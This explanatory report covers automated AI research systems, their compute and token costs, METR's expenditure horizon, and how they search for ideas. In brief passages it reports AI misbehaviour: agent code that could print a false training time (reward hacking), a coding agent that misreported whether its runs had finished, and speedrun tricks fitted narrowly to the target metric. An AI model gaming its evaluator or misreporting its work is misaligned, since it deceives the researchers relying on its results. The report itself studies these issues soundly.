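# Automated AI research systems: compute use, experiment quality and human oversight

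## How an automated research system works

An automated research system is software in which language models propose experiments, run them and use the results to choose the next ones. Most such systems do machine-learning research, because the whole experiment happens on a computer. An idea becomes code, the code trains a model on graphics processors (GPUs), and a program scores the outcome. The language model is an agent, meaning it acts through tools, for example by editing files and starting jobs. Under the definition in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), a system qualifies if the software, not a person, picks the next action within at least one stage of the research. People still normally supply the starting code, the measure of success and the budget.

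### The vocabulary of an experiment

A language model learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The learning rate sets the size of those adjustments, and a schedule changes the learning rate during training, often raising it at the start (warmup) and lowering it towards the end (warmdown). The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a value that someone has to choose before training begins, whereas training finds the parameters.

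In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of about 50 million parameters on a single GPU, a task on which an idea like this takes five minutes to try. They used autoresearch, a public program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits a training script. Karpathy's starting settings have no warmup and lower the learning rate to zero over the last half of training. Suppose the idea is to start the decline sooner, so that it takes up the last 70%. Changing that one number gives a new configuration, which is the group of settings that specify an experiment, including the model, data, loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce), schedule and evaluation. A run is one execution of the experiment, from start to score, crash or stop.

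The baseline is the result from the unchanged settings, which a new idea has to beat. Here it is about 0.991 bits per byte. Bits per byte measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower numbers are better.

Researchers divide their data into three parts. They use training data to adjust the model's parameters and validation data, on which the model does not train, to compare configurations. They hold back the test data until the search is over, because the best of many validation scores is partly due to luck. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, measured this effect in a campaign in which four agents spent 104 hours turning a raw language model into a general assistant. The agents re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, and the mean difference across all 23 was 0.4 points on a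 100-point scale. Zhou and colleagues took their final result from a separate set of tasks that the agents did not know existed.

Results also depend partly on chance through the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a model's starting parameters. Ferreira and colleagues repeated each 24-hour search with three seeds. The best score found by CMA-ES, an established search algorithm, ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829 across the three. That spread is about half as large as the algorithm's greatest improvement over the baseline. A slightly better score in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a new schedule is better.

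### One idea through the loop

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe each step of the research loop in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. Their single agent spent about ten weeks improving an image-recognition model. The schedule idea would go through the same steps.

The agent starts by reading the history of what it has already tried. This uses tokens, the word fragments by which providers count and charge for a model's input and output, but skipping it seems more wasteful. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, tested this with two searches of 200 runs on the same language-model task. Agents that could read the shared history found 16 improvements. Agents that saw little more than the current best score found 3, none of them in the last 125 runs. They also kept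 hitting the time limit for evaluation, in 61.5% of their runs compared with 19.0% for the agents with the history. Each version of the search ran only once, but the gap is large.

Next the agent proposes a change and writes down its reasons. Safdar and Saadeldin allowed only one change per run, so that a better or worse score would have one obvious cause. The agent then writes the code or configuration. For the schedule, this means replacing 0.5 with 0.7 in one line. In Safdar and Saadeldin's campaign, an edit took less than a minute. But if the training script reads its schedule from another file, the new number has no effect and no error message appears. This silent misconfiguration produces an invalid run, which ends with a score but does not test the intended change.

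The job now goes to a scheduler, the program that shares out a cluster's GPUs among its users. Waiting in the queue uses no GPU time, but it was often the longest part of the cycle on Safdar and Saadeldin's shared cluster. Their agent ended its turn as soon as it submitted a job, and a small script restarted the agent when the job finished, so the wait used no tokens either.

Most GPU-hours go to training (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour). The five-minute run of Ferreira and colleagues uses a twelfth of a GPU-hour. In the image-recognition campaign, the median substantive run took about two and a half hours and the longest about six days. Some runs stop before the end, for instance because the model does not fit into the GPU's memory. The completion rate is the share of started runs that end with a score.

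The evaluator is the code that gives a finished run a numerical score. Evaluation can use a lot of compute. In Zhou and colleagues' campaign, a full evaluation took 26 minutes, and evaluations used 22% of the available GPU-hours. The agent must also be unable to change the evaluator. In a task where the goal was to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Ning and colleagues measured the time with a script outside the editable code, because the agent's code could otherwise have printed a false, shorter time. Raising the score in a way that does not serve its purpose is called reward hacking.

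The agent records the outcome, including failures. Safdar and Saadeldin use a log with a fixed form that lists what changed, why, the literature behind the change, the budget and the result. Such a log, together with the code, settings and raw outputs, forms an artifact trace that someone else can use to check the result. A result is usable if it comes from a valid run, survives review and answers the research question, even if the answer is negative.

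The agent then picks its next experiment using a search policy, which is a rule or model that chooses based on the results so far. Safdar and Saadeldin used a very simple policy that keeps a change if the score beats the current best and otherwise undoes it. Their log contains ideas much like the one followed here. A warmup of 5 epochs (passes through the training data) raised accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, and the agent kept it. Much later it tried 10 epochs, gained 0.10 points and kept that too. A warmup of 15 epochs lost 0.07 points, so the agent went back to 10. A gain of 0.02 points is two images in ten thousand, and Safdar and Saadeldin did not budget for repeating every accepted change with other seeds, so the smallest of these gains may be noise.

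### Where the time and money go

The balance between these costs depends mainly on how long a run takes. In the campaign of Zhou and colleagues, a typical turn of agent work lasted 4 seconds, while a typical reinforcement-learning job (training by reward) took 1.6 hours. The agents worked for about 9% of the time and waited for jobs for 87%. The campaign used 3,086 GPU-hours, worth about $10,800 at rental prices, while the agents' own model use cost $1,074.

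When experiments are smaller, tokens account for a larger share of the cost. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a system in which several agents run campaigns of around 50 experiments, each campaign cost about $120–200 in model usage and about $100–600 in GPU time. Nearly all the tokens were input, because an agent repeatedly rereads its instructions and history. The language-model campaigns each took in 84 to 195 million tokens and produced only 1–2% as many. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where each simulation took just 15 to 30 seconds, the researcher agent accounted for 41% of the elapsed time and was the largest expense.

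Ning and colleagues express the pace of a search in a short formula. The time for one run is

τ = τ(run) + τ(evaluation) + τ(queue) + τ(logging)

and N agents working side by side complete

T(N) = N × η / τ

runs per hour, where η is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agents get in each other's way. One agent managed 2.26 runs per hour. Ten specialised agents managed 18.15, which gives an η of about 0.80. The missing fifth went to competition for the same GPUs, the same queue and the same log file.

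Running experiments in parallel keeps the hardware busy. In Zhou and colleagues' campaign, GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents for under 1% of GPU-hours, because each agent could keep several experiments going. Safdar and Saadeldin ran one experiment at a time, which was slower, because they thought parallel runs would make it harder to tell which change had caused which effect.

Human attention is harder to count. Ning and colleagues report that across 1,197 runs in their three main searches, nobody chose an experiment or repaired a failed one, although people had built the tasks and evaluators beforehand. Safdar and Saadeldin spent one to two hours a day watching for trouble during active phases. They also made interventions, which are corrections or instructions given to an agent while it works on a task. In one, they told the agent to favour structural ideas over further tuning.

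### Four kinds of system and their history

Automated research systems differ most in what they are allowed to change. The oldest kind changes only settings. Ding and colleagues trace it from Auto-WEKA (2013), which chose a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters together, to neural architecture search, which from 2017 also chose the network's layout. People fixed the options in advance, and the system judged every attempt by an objective score. A language model can choose the settings instead, but this may not be the best use for one. Ferreira and colleagues gave an agent 14 settings to adjust, including three for the learning-rate schedule. Using a mid-sized open model, the agent improved the score from 0.991 to only 0.9904 (lower is better), while the best of the older algorithms reached 0.9768.

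In a second kind of system, an agent edits code and a fixed metric scores the result. The agent can then write a schedule that wasn't among a preset list of options. When Ferreira and colleagues let the same mid-sized model rewrite the whole training script, it reached 0.9814, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770. Freedom to edit also lets agents build on earlier discoveries. In one search by Ning and colleagues, an agent found and rewrote a slow part of a language model's attention computation. Later runs used the time saved to train on more data, and the model's benchmark score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244. The agents did this by combining known techniques, and Ning and colleagues saw no invention on the scale of a new basic architecture.

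In Zhou and colleagues' October 2026 campaign, agents raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on the hidden tasks from 9.2 to 48.2. This was about the same as the 47.9 scored by the version that the model's developer had trained to follow instructions.

Systems for whole projects go from idea to paper. They choose the question and design the comparison themselves, so their work can't be judged by a single score. Lu, Lu and colleagues presented the AI Scientist in *The AI Scientist* (2024) as the first such system. People gave it a small working experiment, such as training a language model on Shakespeare. It proposed ideas, rated them, and dropped those too close to published work. A coding assistant then ran up to five experiments per idea, retrying up to four times after an error, and wrote the paper, which another language model reviewed.

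Testing about fifty ideas took roughly 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs (Nvidia's data-centre chip of the time), or at most 96 GPU-hours, and each paper cost about $10–15. These figures are out of date. The experiments were tiny and left the GPUs underused, and the language models are several generations old. In the language-modelling experiments, the best-scoring model turned 20 of 52 ideas into papers. One paper from these experiments used a simple trial-and-error method to adjust the learning rate during training. The automated reviewer gave it a 3, compared with an average of about 6 for papers accepted at a leading conference. Lu and colleagues thought the method was unsuitable for the problem, though it happened to work.

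*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that can write its own starting code and explores a tree of experiments, each limited to one hour. The system takes from several hours to more than 15 to produce a paper. The team selected the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three manuscripts to a 2025 conference workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it as planned.

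The fourth kind is coding agents used inside a laboratory. They may work on almost any part of the laboratory's code, but a researcher chooses the question and judges the work. The researcher might ask an agent to add the new schedule to the training code, start the runs, watch them overnight and fix whatever crashes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes such agents. Jungco's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

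## What a usable result costs

Every idea and every run in a research campaign costs money, but only a few lead to a better method. The cost of a usable result therefore depends on both the price of each attempt and the number of attempts that fail.

### From ideas to successes

Suppose a system proposes N ideas at *a* dollars each and tests a share *s* of them, in runs that cost *b* dollars each. A share *c* of these runs ends with a score (the completion rate). Of the runs with a score, a share *v* is valid, and of the valid runs, a share *p* improves on the baseline. The cost per success is the total spending divided by the number of runs that pass every stage:

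cost per success = (N × a + N × s × b) / (N × s × c × v × p) = (a / s + b) / (c × v × p)

N cancels out, so a larger campaign has the same cost per success as long as the shares and prices stay the same.

In an invented example, a system proposes 1,000 ideas at $0.50 each and runs 250 of them at $20 each, for a total of $5,500. Of those runs, 80% (200) complete, 60% of the completed runs (120) are valid, and 5% of the valid runs (six) improve on the baseline. Each success therefore costs about $917, compared with $20 for a single run.

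If validity rises from 60% to 95%, the same money yields 9.5 successes on average, and the cost per success falls to about $579. Free ideas would only lower it to $833. Spending more on ideas can even make sense. At $2 per idea, the total would be $7,000, and the system would break even on cost per success if the share of improvements rose from 5% to about 6.4%.

The formula counts every run at full price, which overstates the cost of runs that crash in the first minute. Invalid runs usually cost the full price because they continue to the end. They can also make a campaign look cheaper than it is. If 5% of the 80 invalid runs in the example happened to show a better score, a team that never checked validity would count ten successes at $550 each.

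### DeepScientist's 21 successes

Few teams publish enough figures to fill in this account, but *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes close. The system it describes starts from a published method and tries to beat it. The team gave it three tasks: working out which agent in a group caused a failure, speeding up a language model's text generation, and detecting AI-written text. A language model rated each new idea, a formula picked the most promising ones, and a coding agent built them into the published code.

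DeepScientist produced about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100 of them (22%). Only 21 beat the existing method, which is 1.9% of the tests and 0.4% of the ideas. The campaign used over 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 950 per success.

Human experts reviewed a sample of 300 failed tests. About 60% had stopped early because of implementation errors, and nearly all the others brought no improvement or made the result worse. If the sample is typical, about 650 of the 1,100 tests stopped early, and the 21 successes came from the remaining 450 or so, a success rate close to 5%. If every test had run to the end, and the ideas in the unfinished tests had been as good as the rest, the system would have found about 50 improvements at roughly 400 GPU-hours each. That GPU-hour figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the extra time needed to finish those tests.

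The coding agent did not reliably report whether its runs had finished. About half of its first attempts had not run completely because of time limits inside the agent, so DeepScientist reran the main script itself after each report of success. People also inspected all the results by hand. The breakdown has no separate figure for invalid runs.

Choosing which ideas to test seems to have been worth the money. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, the success rate was effectively zero, compared with 1–3% for ideas the system selected.

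Each idea cost about $5 in model use, each test about $20 plus roughly one GPU-hour, and each success another $150 for follow-up experiments and a written report. The total was about $100,000, or $4,800 per success, but the unit prices without GPU time add up to only about $50,000. The other half would pay for 20,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, or about 950 per success, yet 1,100 tests at one GPU-hour each would use only 1,100. Weng and colleagues also mention that each test had a server to itself and took 70 minutes on average. With eight GPUs per server, that accounts for about 10,000 GPU-hours. Some of the rest may be idle GPU time, so the figure of 950 GPU-hours per success is rough.

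These successes also vary in value. In text detection, the score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.800 to 0.863, while text generation sped up by only 1.9%. Passing peer review is also harder than beating a baseline. The system wrote five papers, and three human reviewers gave them an average of 5.0 out of 10, about the same as the average submission to a leading conference. The reviewers liked the ideas but found too few benchmarks and too few experiments to explain why the methods worked. The campaign averaged about 4,000 GPU-hours per paper.

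The compute needed per success may also depend on the size of the search. A separate one-week experiment produced one success with four GPUs (about 670 GPU-hours per success) and eleven with sixteen (about 240), though these counts are too small to confirm the difference. Weng and colleagues suspect that the parallel searches benefited from a shared memory of each other's successes and failures.

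### When a failed idea is waste

Negative results can be usable too, so a usable result can cost far less than a success. If all 120 valid runs in the invented example answered a question worth asking, each usable result would cost about $46 instead of $917.

A run that crashes because of a coding error gives no information about the idea, so most of the compute it used is wasted. An invalid run can be worse, because it may lead the agent to drop a good idea. A valid run that shows no improvement is informative if the test was precise enough to detect a worthwhile gain and later agents can find the result and avoid repeating the experiment. Ning and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without access to the history suggests that such records are very useful.

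Even a valid failure rules out only the version that the system tested. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-day entry in a contest to predict how human cells respond when a gene becomes less active. The system started each new search from a list of directions it had already closed. In the first days, it tried shrinking a prediction towards zero when the evidence behind it was weak, which lowered the official score. About two weeks later, the agents brought the idea back with a separate weight for each gene, and it became one of four changes in an entry that set a new best score.

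A faulty evaluator can also make a successful change look like a failure. The contest allowed only two official submissions a day, so Wang and colleagues scored most of their 4,550 experiments on a local substitute. One change lowered the local score by 0.010 points but raised the official score by 0.0115. The cells in the local test came from much more detailed measurements than the contest's cells, which distorted the comparison. Without the official score, the agents might have recorded a good idea as a failure.

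Successes also become more expensive as a campaign goes on, so the average cost per success tends to understate the cost of the next one. Wang and colleagues spent $170 per 0.01 points on the first 56% of their gain and $1,080 per 0.01 points on the rest. Zhou and colleagues spent $2,400 to bring the model's score on the development tasks to about 60, and about $8,000 on the last six points.

### METR's expenditure horizon

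The price of further progress matters most to a laboratory that has to choose between paying an agent and paying a person. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure for this comparison. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does. If A(x) is the improvement that an agent achieves with x dollars, and H(x) is what a person achieves with the same amount, the horizon is the budget x* at which

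A(x*) = H(x*)

The two curves cross only if the agent's progress slows sooner than the person's. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern on seven machine-learning tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the agents.

METR tried the measure on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

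The human side of the comparison comes from two sources. Two of the most active contributors estimated the time behind six of their records at about 140 hours, for a combined speed-up of 9.8%. This is about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked a language model to judge the effort behind all the records. It gave lower figures than the contributors had, so METR scaled its estimates up by a factor of 1.58 and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The human curve is then a straight line, H(x) = x / 2,500 in per cent, and the horizon is

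x* = 2,500 × A(x*)

An agent that has achieved a 1% speed-up by the time it has spent $2,500 has a horizon of $2,500.

METR gave six models up to about $10,000 each for tokens and GPU time. They started from a March 2026 record training time of about 86 seconds and had 32 GPUs for up to five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR then re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest and ended with a speed-up of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 ended with about 1%. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 buys a 4% speed-up. METR summarizes the result as a horizon of $0 to $3,000 after more than $10,000 of spending.

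The result depends heavily on the human estimate, as METR shows by repeating the calculation with other rates:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 figure may be too low. It leaves out the published research behind some records and general thinking time, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. METR estimates that everyone's work on the whole speedrun took only about 1,650 hours. The figure also excludes GPU costs, but these were small, at $3,000 to $4,000 for each of the two contributors across all their records. Both contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one record came from trying about 30 ideas over three days.

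The agents probably spent more than necessary. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR attributes this to its set-up, which gave the agents constant access to all the GPUs. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, because the agents found most of their improvements early and then made little progress.

GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to settings. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about half of GPT-5.5's total speed-up and about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The rejected changes included tricks that work only very close to the contest's exact target.

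The estimates are also out of date. The test didn't include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest about the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Its best run was much longer than theirs, but Fable 5 was also ahead after 24 hours. Prime Intellect plots progress against time and tokens, so these results can't be converted directly into an expenditure horizon, but they suggest that newer models would have a longer one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

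The horizon only covers agents that work alone, but researchers often work alongside agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a first attempt to measure how well the two work together. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a training script, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

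### What published costs leave out

Published costs are hard to compare because teams count different things. Ding and colleagues cite an audit that found cost was the weakest part of the reporting in well-known papers on agent benchmarks. When a paper gives a total, it usually starts with the campaign that worked and leaves out earlier attempts.

Development can use more tokens than the final search. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an agent system for a pattern-finding problem, the project used 229 million tokens. About 131 million (57%) went into early versions that exposed faults such as a stalled loop and a wrong benchmark, and the main search used 98 million. Zhou and colleagues also improved their system after reading the records of earlier campaigns, and their total of about $11,800 covers only the last campaign.

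Counting idle hardware also makes a large difference to the reported cost. Wang and colleagues put their month of work at $7,703, which includes $2 an hour for the 2,020 GPU-hours in which GPUs were in use. Their server had eight GPUs, which provided about 6,500 GPU-hours over 34 days. Renting it for the whole period would cost about $13,000 for the GPUs and $16,700 in all, more than twice the published figure. Zhou and colleagues charged for all the time in which a job held a GPU, which was 93% of the available hours. The GPUs were computing for only about 75%, partly because some steps had to wait for the longest answer in a batch. *AIProver* (2026), on agents that turn mathematical research into computer-checked proofs, uses the strictest method and charges for the full three days of a reservation, however long the agents took.

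Cost estimates also depend on the price assumed for a GPU-hour. Wang and colleagues used $2 for an older type of GPU, Zhou and colleagues used $3.49, and *AIProver* used Amazon's list price of $6.88 for an H100. At these rates, the 950 GPU-hours behind one DeepScientist success would cost from $1,900 to $6,500. Teams with their own hardware may leave out GPU costs altogether. The $3–4 per experiment in *AlphaLab*, for example, covers only tokens. Counting GPU-hours instead of dollars avoids having to choose a price but treats all GPUs as equal. *Scientist World* (2026), a test environment for AI scientists, gives every trial 30 GPU-hours, so a trial that happens to get faster GPUs can fit in more experiments.

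Discounts affect token costs as well. A single $200 subscription covered all of Wang and colleagues' use of Claude Opus 5 over the campaign, and a team paying by the token might have paid a very different amount. Safdar and Saadeldin could only roughly estimate their token use, in the tens of millions, because they hadn't logged it systematically.

Most totals also leave out the cost of human time. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of Lu and colleagues' system, reports a cost of $42 for seven manuscripts, or $6 each. People also spent 25 hours on them, about 3.5 hours each, plus about five hours on installation. At $20 an hour, the human work would cost $70 per manuscript, more than ten times the published price. An undergraduate did most of this work, and an expert's time would cost more. Wang and colleagues' total also includes no pay for the researcher who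 sent 302 messages during the campaign or the developers who updated the software twice in that time.

### Tokens and GPUs

The split between token and GPU costs varies widely, even among systems that do similar work. In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and GPU time made up 78% of the cost across 396 runs.

| Campaign or test | Token cost | GPU cost | GPU share |
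|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | $1,074 | about $10,800 | 91% |
| METR's speedrun test | not listed separately | not listed separately | about 70–90% |
| *RECLAIM* | $1,059 | $3,776 | 78% |
| Wang and colleagues | $3,663, including subscriptions | $4,040 | 52% |
| *The Little Scientist* | a few hundred dollars | none | 0% |

Run length explains much of the difference. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, where runs are very short, the researcher agent reads 50,000–100,000 tokens per round of changes, while the models inside the experiment use 5,000–10,000 per evaluation.

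The choice of language model can matter just as much. In *RECLAIM*, tokens made up about 1% of the cost with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which costs $0.14 per million input tokens, and 39% with Muse Spark 1.2, which costs $1.25 per million. Providers also charge much less for input they have recently processed and stored, with a discount of 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Zhou and colleagues' campaign used about 4.5 billion stored input tokens and 30 million new ones, which helps explain why their agents' model use cost so little.

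## How systems search for ideas

DeepScientist's test of randomly chosen ideas showed that a system's search policy strongly affects how many runs each success takes. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025) treats a research agent as a search policy and a set of operators, which are steps that turn one solution into another, such as fixing a bug or improving working code.

Every policy has to divide its runs between exploitation (refining what already works) and exploration (trying something different). A system that only refines can use all its runs on a mediocre method, while one that only explores never develops a good idea far enough.

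### Keeping or reverting a change

Karpathy's autoresearch uses the same policy as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent. After each five-minute run, it keeps the edit if the validation score has improved and otherwise undoes it. Computer scientists call this greedy search or hill climbing, because every accepted step has to improve the score.

Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy let the agent run for two days. It carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy then made the same changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster, so at least some of the gains were not specific to the small model.

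One user, writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly, ran 40 experiments overnight with the same set-up. The agent kept nine changes and discarded 28, and three runs crashed. The success rate may be higher than Karpathy's because early improvements are easier to find. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment, which fitted more adjustments into the five minutes. Short tests favour changes like this, which may not help in a longer run.

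Greedy search also can't accept a step that improves the score only after later steps. Suppose a new model layout needs a lower learning rate. If the agent tests the layout alone, the score gets worse, and the agent discards the layout before trying the lower rate.

### Tree search

A tree search keeps earlier versions of the code so that it can return to them. Each node holds one version and its result, and its children are versions made from it. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that grow their trees with three operators. Draft writes a first solution, Debug repairs a node whose code failed, and Improve tries to raise the score of a node that works. The system can therefore continue a line of work after a crash, or leave a disappointing branch for another one.

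The 2026 version of the AI Scientist, from Yamada and colleagues, divides its tree search into four stages, each with its own budget. It first gets a basic version of the experiment to run, then tunes the hyperparameters, then carries out the main research plan, and finally runs ablations, which remove parts of the method to see which ones matter. Within a stage, a language model picks the most promising node to build on (best-first search), and the system tries to repair broken nodes. Each stage starts from the best node of the previous one. Separate budgets stop an early stage, such as tuning, from using up the runs meant for the research question. Papers from larger trees scored higher with an automated reviewer.

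Other tree searches choose nodes with a formula. Monte Carlo tree search typically gives each branch *i* the value

U(i) = average score(i) + c × √(ln N / n(i))

where n(i) is the number of runs in that branch, N is the number of runs in all the branches from the same parent, and c is a constant. The system expands the branch with the highest value. The average score rewards exploitation, and the square root rewards exploration because it is larger for branches with few runs.

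For example, suppose branch A has an average score of 0.60 after 15 runs and branch B has 0.50 after five. If c is 0.5, A gets a value of 0.82 and B gets 0.89, so the next run goes to B. If c is 0.1, the values are 0.64 and 0.58, and the run goes to A. DeepScientist picks its ideas with a related formula.

It isn't clear that this extra machinery helps. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used the same language model and code editor, and each had 100 runs per task, so that differences in the results would come from their strategies. The score is the improvement over the baseline divided by the difference between the worst and best possible results, averaged over three attempts at each task. Zou and colleagues later added a seventh agent of their own, AdaptiveSearch.

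| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | greedy at first, then several branches | 0.208 |
| AI Scientist, later version | best-first tree search | 0.193 |
| autoresearch | keep or revert | 0.192 |
| AIDE | tree search that improves the best node or repairs failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | evolutionary search | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist, original version | separate ideas, with no feedback between them | 0.132 |
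| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

Autoresearch and the later AI Scientist had almost the same average score but did well on different tasks. On a task about protecting the privacy of training data, autoresearch scored 0.575 and the AI Scientist 0.482. On one of the tasks about learning from unlabelled images, autoresearch scored 0.003 and the AI Scientist 0.113.

Zou and colleagues think the better search method depends on how common improvements are. Greedy search progresses quickly when many small edits raise the score, but it gets stuck when most edits fail. A system with several branches then has more chances to find an improvement. Autoresearch came first on the tasks where improvements were common and sixth on those where they were rare.

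AdaptiveSearch builds on this explanation. It starts exactly like autoresearch, then opens several branches from the best versions found so far after a set number of consecutive runs without improvement. Its lead is small compared with the variation between repeated attempts, and Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks into the two groups only after seeing the results. They also replaced each agent's own code editor and some of its other tools, which may have hurt the more complex agents most.

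### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search works with a population of ideas and makes new ones from those that did well. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) applied this method to two problems in language-model training. A language model wrote the ideas in plain English, and a program turned them into code and ran them.

One of the problems was post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The system had to improve how a 1.5-billion-parameter model learns to solve mathematics problems. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. The model trained with GRPO reached 48.0% accuracy.

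With 50 ideas per round, the search goes as follows:

1. The language model proposes 50 ideas, and the system tests them all.
2. In the second round, the system collects the ideas that beat the baseline and asks the model for 25 variants that combine their strengths.
3. It then shows the model a random sample of all earlier ideas, good and bad, and asks for 25 that are completely different.
4. It tests these 50 ideas and adds the results to the record.
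5. Later rounds follow the same steps, but with more variants and fewer new ideas.

One idea from the search adjusted the mix of easy and hard problems based on the model's recent progress. It scored 64.0%, high enough that the search could generate variants of it. Another idea gave extra weight to the words that the model had paid most attention to when it answered correctly. It scored 45.2%, below the baseline, so the search could use it only as an example of what to move away from.

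Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best result, 69.4%, by the third round, after discovering that a simpler algorithm than GRPO worked better here and then tuning its settings. Students in a Stanford course had worked on the same problem, and the best reached 68.8%. The 0.6-point lead could easily be luck, because the score is the highest validation accuracy during a run, and the search picked the best of hundreds of runs without checking it on separate test data. The 21-point improvement over the baseline is too large to be luck.

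The other problem came from the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR used for its expenditure horizon. To make the runs comparable, Si and colleagues trained every model for 25 minutes on eight GPUs and compared the validation loss (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.5 lowered it from 3.255 to 3.141 in the last of ten rounds. The contest itself measures the time needed to reach a loss of 3.28. Claude's best solution took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline and 2.1 for the human record at the time. The search therefore improved greatly on a weak starting point, but many contributors working for a year and a half had got much further.

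Feedback from earlier runs helped. Si and colleagues compared the search with best-of-N sampling, in which a model proposes the same number of ideas without seeing any results and the system keeps the best. They used GPT-5 on the nanoGPT problem, with 80 ideas per round. The two methods were about equal at first, but the search was clearly ahead from the second round on.

Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions with more rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. All three models date from 2025, and Prime Intellect's results on a related contest suggest that newer models improve more before levelling off.

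Exploration can look wasteful on average even when it finds the best result. Si and colleagues sorted the ideas into changes to settings and changes to the algorithm. On the nanoGPT problem, GPT-5's changes to settings had an average loss of 3.254, almost the same as the baseline. Its changes to the algorithm were much worse on average, at 3.894, but the best of them reached 3.170, compared with 3.195 for the best change to settings. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the post-training problem, however, the best result came from a change to settings.

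### Training the idea generator

In evolutionary search, the language model's parameters stay fixed, and it learns from earlier results only through its prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to propose ideas that score well. Si and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B, an open model, on the same two problems. In each round, the model proposed 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for nanoGPT. For post-training, the reward was the accuracy, and for nanoGPT it was one divided by the loss. Ideas whose code failed got a reward of zero.

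The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the post-training problem and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the nanoGPT problem. Both averages stayed below what the unmodified baselines would have earned (0.480 and about 0.307), partly because so many ideas failed to run. The highest reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend, which is a poor result for research, where one excellent idea is worth more than many acceptable ones.

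Si and colleagues traced the problem to a loss of variety in the model's ideas. On nanoGPT, the model increasingly proposed two simple changes: replacing one standard layer with a similar one, and averaging the model's parameters over several points in training. These two changes made up 51 of 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by round 68. The model's reasoning before each answer also became shorter. Early in training, ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

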